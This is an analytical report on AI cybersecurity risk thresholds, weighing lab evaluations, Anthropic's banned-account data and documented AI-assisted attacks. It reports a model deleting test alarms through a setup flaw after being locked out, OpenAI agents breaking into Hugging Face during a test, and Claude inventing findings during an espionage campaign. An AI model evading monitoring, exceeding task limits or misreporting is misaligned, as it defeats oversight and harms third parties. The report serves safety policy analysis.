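Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Neither Critical condition includes cost, but for an attacker who can already find such flaws, that saving could matter more than a new record.

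Anthropic had a similar model, Mythos Preview, in the spring but no cyber threshold to apply to it. It found that the model could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and withheld it from general release largely for that reason. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision.

### What the tests leave out

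OpenAI acknowledges that capture-the-flag exercises miss "the capabilities that turn point exploits into scalable, resilient cyber operations". The largest omission is defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI's earlier cyber ranges had none, and they had no penalty for setting off alarms.

Irregular does test whether models can avoid detection, in separate tasks, and the results look quite different from the rest.

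| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks, average success | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, average success | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection, average success | 53% | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios finished at least once | 0 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Detection may be a bottleneck that these models have barely eased. The comparison is rough because Irregular may have changed some tasks between February and September. A 52% success rate is also still useful to an attacker who can try again elsewhere. Detection also hindered GPT-5.3-Codex in one of OpenAI's simulated networks. The model set off enough alarms to be locked out, then used a mistake in the test's setup to delete the alarms. It failed once OpenAI fixed the mistake.

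The evaluator also chooses the target, whereas a criminal group has to find companies that are vulnerable, able to pay and unlikely to call the police. A model that breaks into every network it is shown may not help with that. The test ends when the model reaches the flag or takes control of the network, but the group would still have to negotiate, collect the ransom and launder it. If breaking in makes up half of a group's work and a model does it instantly, the speed-up formula gives at most twice as many victims.

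These tests also don't show what happens when one group runs many operations at once. Astra's 64 copies worked on a single target. Evaluators repeat their tests many times, but every run starts fresh in its own isolated network. Forty simultaneous attacks on real companies would share accounts, servers and methods. A security company that spotted one attack could warn the other thirty-nine victims, and the AI provider might close the accounts behind all of them.

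### Laboratory scores and criminals' output

A model can therefore meet the scaling criterion in the laboratory while attackers complete no more operations than before. If a model does the fifth member's work, the crew can add only as many victims as its negotiators have time for, however many networks the model could break into.

Attackers may also lack access to the model. AISI tested Astra without the safeguards that a criminal would have to get past. Attackers could avoid that obstacle by using models with downloadable weights, but The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, these models were about seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A positive laboratory result may therefore come months before a rise in attacks, and defenders may be able to prevent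 that rise if they use the time well.

A model can also remove a bottleneck without scoring well on hacking tests. GPT-5 solved only about a quarter of OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises, but it could write to victims in many languages and summarise stolen files. With that help, the lone criminal who spent eighteen of every twenty hours on chores might have been able to attack several times as many victims. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on High includes those chores, so even a large gain of this kind would not change any of the scores.

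Testing the model alone also misses what a person can do with it. Although GPT-5.3-Codex finished none of Irregular's scenarios alone, Irregular thought it offered a notable boost to moderately skilled operators and eased bottlenecks when someone gave it a clearly defined task. A human operator can supply the planning that the model lacked. If Irregular was right, attackers using the model could have completed more attacks from February 2026.

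## What data on banned accounts shows about who gains from AI

Some attackers use ordinary accounts with AI companies, which can see their requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These users chose their own targets and tools and had their own reasons to succeed, so they resemble real attackers far more than trial volunteers do. But account records, unlike trials, don't include a comparable group working without AI.

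### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its threat-intelligence investigators. It banned other accounts that year, but Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify the activity under MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 instances of 482 methods. A user banned after two vague questions probably left too little to classify, so the sample over-represents people with long, detailed records.

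Anthropic then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers | Where the points come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, threat-intelligence signals, attempts to avoid detection | Claude grades skill from the user's prompts and use of tools |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and the risk of the interface | Coding agents and programmatic access get the most interface points |
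| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement | Safety classifiers and human investigators |

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to notice a user who has built working malware even if there is no known victim, and an inexperienced user who has produced something dangerous without meaning to. They acknowledge that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

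This makes the score a poor substitute for expected harm, since an account could score 70 with no impact. The score also can't rise in proportion to the number of victims. If a group extorted ten times as many companies, most of the change would appear in the impact component, which is capped at 30 points.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues suggest that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations.

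Very few accounts were near the top of the scale. Anthropic shared eleven months of the data, covering 793 accounts, with the telecommunications company Verizon for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of these accounts, or at most seven, High or Critical. Unless the final month was very unusual, the rise was almost entirely a shift from Low to Medium.

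A modest change in scores could produce that shift. If, for illustration, the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average would lift the share above the line from 33% to 56%.

Scores could rise that much without any attacker becoming more dangerous. One part of the score reflects the model's capabilities, so the same request might score higher after Anthropic releases a better model. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the ratings, so more sensitive classifiers could also raise the score of a user who behaved as before. Such classifiers would also change which accounts Anthropic caught.

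Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Better detection alone would explain the rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching medium-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big change in one year, so detection probably isn't the full explanation, but the published figures don't rule it out.

The strongest evidence of a real change comes from what users asked for. Between the two halves of the year, instances of AI help with finding user accounts inside a network rose 8.9%, and those with automated data theft rose 6.2%. Help with building attack tools fell 12%, and help with phishing (messages that trick people into giving attackers access) fell 8.6%. These shifts fit the claim that attackers are using AI later in their operations, but they are small. The median account used AI for 16 methods in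 both halves, and Guru and colleagues describe the concentration on early stages as stable over the year. Attackers' behaviour probably changed, but by much less than the risk ratings suggest.

### Skill and the rest of the score

Guru and colleagues also removed the skill grade from the score and found a correlation of 0.28 between the grade and what remained, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled users got AI help with about 16 methods on average and the most skilled with about 20.

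Anthropic concludes that AI can now do work inside a victim's network for people who lack the knowledge to do it themselves. A weak correlation gives only limited support to this claim of novice uplift. The score measures how worrying an account is, not how much the model helped. If a beginner and a veteran both score 50, the beginner may be able to attack someone for the first time, while the veteran may be attacking ten times as many companies, saving a week of work, or getting nothing that a search engine wouldn't have provided. Distinguishing these cases requires a baseline, which the records don't contain.

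The skill grades are also uncertain. Claude assigns them partly from the tools an account used, and 80% of the users worked through Claude Code, an agent that can run tools itself. Claude could therefore mistake a beginner with a good agent for an expert, or an expert who types short, careless instructions for a beginner. Random errors like these make any correlation look weaker than it is.

The way accounts entered the sample could have made the link between skill and risk look weaker or stronger than it is. If Anthropic tends to notice unskilled users only when they do something blatant, the unskilled accounts in the sample will look unusually dangerous, and the link will look too weak. If skilled users are good at hiding, Anthropic may catch only the most active of them, which would make the link look too strong. The sample also leaves out the most careful attackers and anyone who runs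 a downloadable model on their own computers.

When Guru and colleagues dropped skill from the score, the ranking of the accounts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But skill is one of four items in a part worth 35 points, so removing it would rarely move an account far in the ranking.

The comparison between 16 methods and 20 has a simpler problem, because it measures the help people sought rather than what they achieved. A log of requests from the novices in RAND's trial would have shown them working on one stage after another, although almost none finished the harder attacks.

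### Preparation and live operations

Most of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 (67%) used it to help write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Four kinds of late-stage activity together made up 8.7% of all instances.

Many of these users may have received productivity-only uplift, if preparation wasn't what limited the number of attacks they could carry out, but the records can't confirm this. If a criminal was held back mainly by a lack of programming skill, Claude removed that bottleneck by writing the program. The program could then run against thousands of victims without contacting Claude again, so a large increase in attacks might leave a single request in the logs.

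Attackers may also do the later work with another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some use different AI models at different points in an operation. Anthropic would then see the attackers write the malware, and a competitor might see their messages to the victims.

The 54 accounts that used AI to move around inside networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues found that this method distinguished high-risk accounts better than any other. The result may be partly circular, because their system also scores methods, and this one is among those with the highest risk weight. The 54 accounts are a reason to worry that other attackers use AI this way, but they are too few to show how common the practice is among attackers in general.

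In the second half of the year, more low- and mid-skill users turned to AI for live operations, and not only for preparation. This is the finding closest to the novice-uplift criterion, but Guru and colleagues don't say how many such users there were. If Anthropic's investigators confirmed that even twenty such people had broken into real companies, that would be better evidence than any trial so far, because the trials involved no real victims or criminals. The published finding shows that less skilled people are attempting this work with AI, but not how often they succeed.

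Only one attacker scored 100, a state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 methods, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to orchestration. The group had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide what to do next, with people stepping in at a few points. Such software would matter a great deal for operational scaling, because the number of attacks would depend much less on the operators' working hours.

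But the score can't show that orchestration was the reason. It also depends on threat-intelligence signals and real damage, and a state group that had broken into government systems would have scored well on both even if its members had typed every command themselves. Guru and colleagues' point about counting methods is stronger, since an evaluator who ranked attackers by the number of methods they used would have missed this one.

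### New abilities, more volume or faster work

Other companies' reports cover different services and victims, and many describe attackers doing familiar work faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it. One scam network, apparently in Cambodia, wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that investigates break-ins, called AI a "massive friction reducer" in its *Incident Response Report* (2026) and said it cut the manual effort of attacking several targets.

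In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), again described "productivity gains", this time in choosing targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Both descriptions can be true, since a few groups may experiment while most save time. Readers can easily mistake a headline about the newest case for a description of typical use.

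By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting a move to "industrial-scale" use of AI. It described one group sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check ways of exploiting them, work that Google considered impractical without AI. This example shows scale in the number of requests, not in the number of victims. In the clearest case of a new ability, from the same report, Google believes that criminals used AI to develop a zero-day exploit for a planned mass attack. Google's discovery of the flaw may have prevented the attack.

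To gauge how new the AI-assisted methods in Anthropic's data were, Verizon counted the known malicious programs that already used each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a method used by at most one known program. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

This is good evidence against widespread peak-capability uplift in 2025, although Anthropic sorted the activity into an existing catalogue, which has no category for a completely new method. It isn't evidence against novice uplift, because a method that 55 programs already use may still be entirely new to a novice. It doesn't establish scaling either, because Verizon counted programs, not attacks.

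### Did attacks succeed more often?

Verizon also has a large collection of actual breaches, which the AI companies mostly lack. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a victim's systems, so if AI made phishing much more effective, phishing should have caused a growing share of breaches. Its share was 16%, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may be improving less experienced groups' English without making them more successful.

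A constant share of breaches can hide growth if the total is rising. Verizon can't easily tell whether it is, because its data come from almost a hundred contributors who don't see every breach. The share also leaves out fraud against individuals, where better language might help most. Even so, the flat share is a reason not to assume that a popular use of AI is a successful one.

Exploiting software flaws accounted for 32% of the AI-assisted methods of entry. It also became the most common way into victims' systems overall, at 31% of breaches. In *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announced the report, Verizon said attackers were using AI to cut the time needed to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

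Defenders were also getting slower. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. Any of this could have increased break-ins without help from AI. Verizon also found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay and that the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875, so if AI did bring criminals more victims, it didn't make the typical one more profitable.

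The breaches Verizon studied occurred between October 2024 and November 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's data on banned accounts ends in March 2026, six months before the release of Astra. Neither dataset can show what attackers do with models that finish hardened test networks for a few hundred dollars.

### Account records and the wording of thresholds

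A developer can't use records of banned accounts to show that a model is below a capability threshold, because it sees only the accounts it catches, on its own service, after release. Anthropic's study also covers only cyber activity, whereas three of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams and four concern covert influence operations. Either report alone could mislead a reader about what criminals mainly use AI for. Most of the losses reported to the FBI come from fraud, so a study organised around methods of breaking into computer systems will miss much of the crime that AI could increase.

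Records can still show that a threshold has been crossed. For the novice-uplift criterion, a developer would need confirmed victims of people with no prior relevant skill, and some reason to think they couldn't have bought a ready-made tool instead. An investigator could look for both in a few dozen accounts. The weak correlation with skill is more useful for deciding whom to monitor. A company that watched only apparent beginners, or only apparent experts, would miss many of the accounts that Anthropic found most worrying. That favours safeguards that apply to all users, and it fits the wording of OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, which doesn't specify a type of actor.

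A developer applying the operational-scaling criterion should count completed operations per attacker. Anthropic's logs may show how many organisations an account worked on each month and how long it spent on each, but the study reports neither. Anthropic's investigators could compare the same users' activity before and after the release of a new model. A sharp rise in the number of victims per user would be far better evidence of scaling than a rise in a risk score.

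The number of banned accounts doesn't reliably show the number of attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who register accounts automatically and switch between them to avoid limits and bans. Five people sharing thirty accounts would look like thirty small operators, and counting victims per account would miss most of the growth in victims per attacker. Investigators would have to group accounts run by the same people before counting attackers or victims.

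Anthropic could test whether changes in detection explain the increase by running one fixed version of its classifiers over the records from both halves of the year and scoring the accounts again. Any increase that remained couldn't come from a change in the classifiers. The test will matter more in the next study because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk accounts, which will probably raise their share of bans even if attackers behave the same way.

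## Documented attacks measured against both criteria

Records of banned accounts show what attackers asked a model to do, but rarely what happened to the victims. Investigators who follow one attacker for weeks can sometimes find out, and five investigations give enough detail to test both criteria.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to extort organisations and a ransomware seller with little technical skill. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an intruder who got into hundreds of firewalls, which guard the edge of an organisation's network. The latest case, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), involves a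 lone hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who attacked political parties and media in Europe.

Capability thresholds apply to models, so an attack can only be evidence that a model has the ability in question. The table gives a verdict on that evidence for each criterion. The verdicts don't take into account the amount of harm, because none of these attacks came close to causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

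| | Extortionist, 2025 | Ransomware seller, 2025 | Espionage group, 2025 | Firewall intruder, early 2026 | Hacktivist, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability before AI | Not reported, probably skilled | Little | High, with state backing | Low to medium | Not reported |
| What AI did | Helped break in, sorted stolen data, set and wrote ransom demands | Wrote the ransomware | 80–90% of the tactical work | Planned attacks and wrote tools | Looked for weak points, wrote tools, ran parts of the attacks |
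| Limit that AI lifted | Working hours of a team | Programming skill | Possibly operators' hours | Skill and working hours | Working hours of a team |
| Outcome | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month | Kits on sale for $400 to $1,200, no reported victims | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
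| Evidence of novice uplift? | No | Of a new skill, not of harm | No | Yes, against weak targets | Unclear |
| Evidence of operational scaling? | Yes, but no baseline | Depends on unknown customers | Weak | Yes | Yes, but no baseline |
| Was a developer treating a model as over a cyber threshold? | None reported | None reported | None reported | OpenAI, from the 26th day | OpenAI, but the attacker used Claude |

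### One person doing a team's work

The extortion case resembles the crew of five reduced to one member. In one month of 2025, a criminal using Claude potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, picked out the valuable data, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom demands, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were typically between $75,000 and $500,000. A crew with help only in breaking in would soon have run out of time to negotiate, but here Claude also did part of that work. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

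This person was probably not a novice. They gave Claude a file setting out how they preferred to work, which a beginner would struggle to write. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, seemed to assume the same in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, where he described a sophisticated attacker who can now do alone what used to take a team.

Anthropic doesn't report how many organisations this person attacked before using Claude, so any claim about scaling needs another baseline. Murray and colleagues assumed that a ransomware group of ten people completes about 13 attacks on small companies a year. At that rate, the group would need sixteen months to reach 17 victims. This comparison overstates AI's effect, because "potentially affected" is a looser test than a completed attack and Anthropic was more likely to notice someone in a busy month.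 But even if the true number were a fifth of the 17 reported, this person would have outpaced the whole group.

If each victim lost the $800,000 that Murray and colleagues assume, the month's damage was about $13.6 million. Roughly 1,200 people would have to keep up that pace all year to add $200 billion in damage. Whether such attacks could cause severe harm therefore depends mostly on how many people copy them.

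The ransomware seller worked from the United Kingdom and had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have written the encryption, or fixed the program when it failed, without Claude. The novice-uplift criterion describes this kind of new ability, but it also requires harm, and Anthropic reports offers for sale rather than victims. Criminals could already buy ransomware from other sellers, so the customers may have gained only one more supplier.

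In the same report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking developer who already understood Windows well and relied on Claude to write malware. Claude may have only made this developer more productive. A victim's investigators who saw only the finished programs would have a hard time telling which author needed the help and which was saving time.

### The dispute over the espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.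 This attacker later scored 100 out of 100 for risk.

If a handful of successes out of 30 means four or five, the group succeeded against about one target in seven. Nobody outside the group knows its success rate without AI, so this could be an improvement or a decline. Anthropic replies partly by pointing to the victims, which it says included major technology corporations and government agencies. A spy may value one government network more than a hundred small companies. Guru and colleagues later described the victims as government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which sounds broader than the original account. Neither account gives an exact number of victims.

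Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed that logins worked when they didn't, and it presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic acknowledges these errors and calls them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It doesn't say how much time the operators spent checking Claude's claims, which matters for scaling. If people do 15% of the work and the model does the rest instantly, throughput can reach at most 6.7 times its original level. If checking adds another 10% of the original workload, the limit falls to four times.

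Even the 80 to 90% figure is hard to use in that calculation. Anthropic derived it from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, the model made several requests a second, so it would account for most of the activity even if much of what it did was useless. The speed-up formula uses the share of human working time that the model replaced, which could be much lower or about the same, and outsiders can't tell which.

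Anthropic sells the model, and its report ends by arguing that the same abilities are crucial for defence. Other investigators can't easily check the report's claims because it includes no technical traces that another security company could look for in its own records. MITRE lists the campaign in its catalogue of attackers' methods, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and adds little confirmation.

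Anthropic notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. Its September 2026 report publishes technical traces for several newer campaigns and describes the same way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated. Governments and other companies have also reported attacks by AI agents. This evidence makes the 2025 account easier to believe. Doubts are now more about how much the AI contributed than about whether the 2025 campaign happened.

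The case is still weak evidence for the operational-scaling criterion. Anthropic says the group's software let it reach an "operational scale typically associated with nation-state campaigns", but this was a well-resourced state group that could presumably have reached that scale without AI by assigning more people. If so, AI saved labour without necessarily increasing the number of victims. However, the group apparently handed its access to other teams once the first intrusions had succeeded. If those teams had been waiting for work, breaking in was the bottleneck, and using AI for it could have increased the number of victims.

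### When a low-skilled attacker reaches scale

Anthropic warned in November 2025 that less experienced groups could mount attacks like this one. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, an average of about fifteen a day. AWS rated the intruder's own ability as low to medium and concluded that the operation would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

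The evidence is unusually good because the intruder left attack plans, victims' data and working notes, including records of failures, on a publicly accessible server. The intruder used at least two commercial AI services and could follow their instructions, but got stuck whenever a target didn't match the plan, and usually moved on to an easier one. According to the notes, one confirmed victim's main systems were well protected.

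This case meets both criteria because a person with limited skill did something that used to take skilled people, and did it hundreds of times. It also shows how a trial of novices can miss the danger. Suppose one device in a hundred is weak enough for such a person to break into. If twenty volunteers each attack one device, there is an 82% chance that none of them succeeds, and the researchers would probably report no uplift. An automated search of 60,000 devices would find about 600 weak ones. In RAND's trial, each participant attempted each challenge once, so the trial measured the chance of success but not how many attempts AI lets a person make.

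The device count overstates the number of completed operations, however, because some firewalls belonged to the same organisation and getting past one is only an early stage of an attack. AWS confirmed that the intruder took over the central account systems of several organisations. It also saw preparations that often come before ransomware, but it doesn't report any ransom demands. Like the crew with four hundred prepared targets, the intruder may have had far more ways in than time or skill to use them.

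The intruder failed against hardened targets, so an evaluator who treated OpenAI's examples for its High level as requirements would conclude that nothing relevant had happened.

The two criteria are hard to tell apart in a North Korean fraud scheme that places workers in remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities and collects their pay. North Korea used to train these workers for years at elite institutions, which limited how many it could place. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, people who apparently can't write basic code or professional English without Claude now pass the interviews and keep the jobs. This is novice uplift for each worker, and it is operational scaling for the programme because it removes the training bottleneck. When an operation lacks skilled people, the two criteria describe the same change, and the classification depends on whether the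 evaluator counts the worker or the programme as the actor.

Anthropic doesn't say how many more workers North Korea has placed by using Claude. It infers the workers' lack of skill from their questions to Claude, including one about what a smiley face meant.

### Later in 2026

The hacktivist's campaign is probably the strongest later case, because Anthropic reports failures as well as successes. One French-speaking person tracked 42 targets in the spring of 2026 and broke into at least 14. They stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members and of student applicants, some of them minors. Claude also helped them build a search service that they published on the dark web, letting anyone look up people connected to the political movement they opposed.

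Anthropic presents the campaign as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious threats, but doesn't show what this person could do beforehand. The attacker discovered a previously undocumented flaw with Claude's help and used it against at least four websites. Claude may have given a beginner a new ability or helped a competent programmer work faster. The campaign is better evidence of scaling because one person worked alone against 42 targets, although there is also no earlier campaign to compare it with.

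For a month, the hacktivist ran the whole operation on access credentials stolen from other Anthropic customers. Those customers paid for the computing, and the attacks looked like their activity. An investigator counting victims per account would have attributed this one attacker's victims to many innocent companies.

Other attackers in the report were less obviously beginners. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated system for finding software flaws, which found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. According to Anthropic's own account, the students belonged to a larger team, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. As undergraduates, both might be counted as novices, but at least one was on the way to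 becoming a professional.

Anthropic thinks the supply of working exploits and the supply of people able to use them have historically limited cyber operations. The students' team mainly eased the shortage of exploits. It targeted about fifty organisations, but Anthropic describes few confirmed break-ins, so the additional exploits did not quickly lead to many more victims.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group behind several large data thefts, are a clearer example of skilled attackers speeding up. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The attacker later collected access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The number of victims partly reflects the choice of target, because the provider stored data for many companies. An evaluator would therefore find a large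 increase in throughput by counting victims but almost none by counting the breach as a single operation.

None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. Safeguards may have kept attackers away from those models, or attackers may not have needed them. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had, so the cases are weak evidence about typical misuse.

By autumn, government agencies were reporting larger numbers of attacks but giving less detail about who carried them out. In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which had succeeded. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) notes that the victims came forward voluntarily and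 that the attackers are unknown. Companies often don't notice failed attacks, let alone report them, so these figures can't be read as a success rate. According to the same article, Italy's incident response team saw AI agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours.

Open tools appear in many of these reports. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes Chinese-speaking attackers who got access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's NCSC says it has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency also thinks these tools offer the typical attacker "no new capability", according to *UK cyber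 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

That fairly directly describes operational scaling without peak capability, but it doesn't establish how the tools would help a novice.

Downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months in AISI's tests. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. If the lag held, attackers gained access to roughly that level of ability without safeguards in September, just as the NCSC noticed the rise. The timing is suggestive but could easily be a coincidence, since the lag estimate comes from one kind of test and new attack software appeared during the same period.

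The public register *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks reported since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have done. AI carried out some of the attack work itself in 79 of the 177 attacks reported in 2026 up to mid-November (45%), compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 (16%). The register counts published reports, and journalists have become more interested in such attacks. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. Each of the five cases in the table rests mainly on one company's account.

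### Thresholds in force at the time

The extortionist, the ransomware seller and the espionage group all operated before OpenAI treated any model as High, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. A defender of the current thresholds could fairly reply that they are meant for severe harm, and that these attacks fell far short of it. The extortion of 17 victims was a problem for the health services involved, but a framework for catastrophes does not have to prevent events of that kind.

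However, the extortion case is a real example of a gain that hacking tests can miss. Anthropic reported it in the same month that GPT-5, a close rival of Claude, did poorly on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises. Models of that generation could apparently already do much of a team's routine work against weakly defended organisations.

### No confirmed biological attack

No public report confirms that anyone, novice or expert, has carried out a biological attack with AI's help. The closest published evidence is a set of five cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, all involving working scientists whose research on viruses or toxins could be used for harm as well as good. Anthropic withheld their names and countries, and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

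The help they received was mostly the kind that saves an expert time. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models, and Anthropic judged the weaker models' contribution to be mainly clerical. In another case, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. In the two toxin cases, the classifiers let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. A safeguard that follows the novice-uplift criterion closely will tend to miss trained people working on something new. Anthropic concluded from these cases that it needs to verify users as well as screen their requests.

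Zero attacks is weak evidence about the risk. In the invented example with a thousand novices, AI added a tenth of an epidemic a year. If epidemics at that rate happen independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in a given number of years is

*e*^(−rate × years)

For four years, roughly the time since chatbots came into wide use, that gives a chance of no epidemic of *e*^(−0.4), or 67%. So even if AI had been causing 100,000 expected deaths a year throughout, we would most likely have seen no epidemic. Four years without one would be surprising, with a chance below 5%, only if the rate were above about 0.75 epidemics a year. Models were also much weaker than today's for most of that time, so there is even less relevant experience to learn from.

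The absence of documented AI-enabled biological attacks rules out a world in which AI already makes such attacks frequent, as it seems to do with break-ins. It is also consistent with the laboratory trial in which most volunteers failed even with unrestricted models. It can't show that safeguards are unnecessary, since working safeguards would also prevent attacks. Failed attempts may also go unnoticed, since someone who gives up in a rented laboratory may leave nothing for the police to find.

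### An attack with no malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, without any criminal asking them to. Neither criterion fits the event well, because it involved no novice whose abilities had grown and no criminal group whose number of victims had risen.

OpenAI's High level does not specify who acts, so it could cover a model acting on its own, and it comes with safeguards against the model's own behaviour. The agents still got out. Criteria about attackers can at best serve as an indirect warning here, assuming that a model able to help a criminal carry out many more break-ins can also commit one by itself. A developer would learn more by testing whether its agents stay within the limits of a task when breaking them would help.

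## Whether productivity gains alone should trigger safeguards

A developer has to decide what to do about a large gain in speed before anyone knows whether it will produce more victims. Productivity-only uplift, strictly defined, adds no victims, so it seems an odd reason to put safeguards on a model, but the developer can't tell at first whether a gain is of that kind. It soon learns from tests and customers that a new model writes programs or messages faster. Whether that work was holding criminals back depends on how each group is organised, and some groups may use the saved time or money to get whatever they lack.

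Developers make most of the arguments against a productivity trigger. The best argument for one comes from the GovAI researchers Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who say that efficiency gains alone could make cybercrime far more costly. Magic goes further and bases its cyber threshold on the cost of attacks. OpenAI and Google once had productivity thresholds for cyberattacks too, but dropped them.

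### The case against

The most common objection to triggering safeguards on productivity gains alone is that almost any good coding model would qualify. Read literally, the novel-weapons threshold in Anthropic's own policy covered many models that only made people more productive. Anthropic conceded this and, seven weeks later, rewrote the threshold to test whether a model relieves a bottleneck caused by scarce specialists.

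Speed and danger are harder to separate in cybersecurity, because a model that writes software well also tends to be good at hacking it. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributes any cyber skills it has to general improvement. A threshold based on programming speed would therefore apply to nearly every strong coding model, including those whose developers did not intend them for hacking.

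Supporters of a productivity threshold can answer by setting it higher. Google's February 2025 threshold required AI to make attacks about ten times cheaper, which is far rarer than faster programming. But evaluators would then have to measure the whole attack, not just one task. By the speed-up formula, a tenfold gain also requires AI to speed up more than 90% of the work, and a model that does so has very likely removed a bottleneck. A productivity threshold strict enough to exclude ordinary coding models is therefore close to the operational-scaling criterion.

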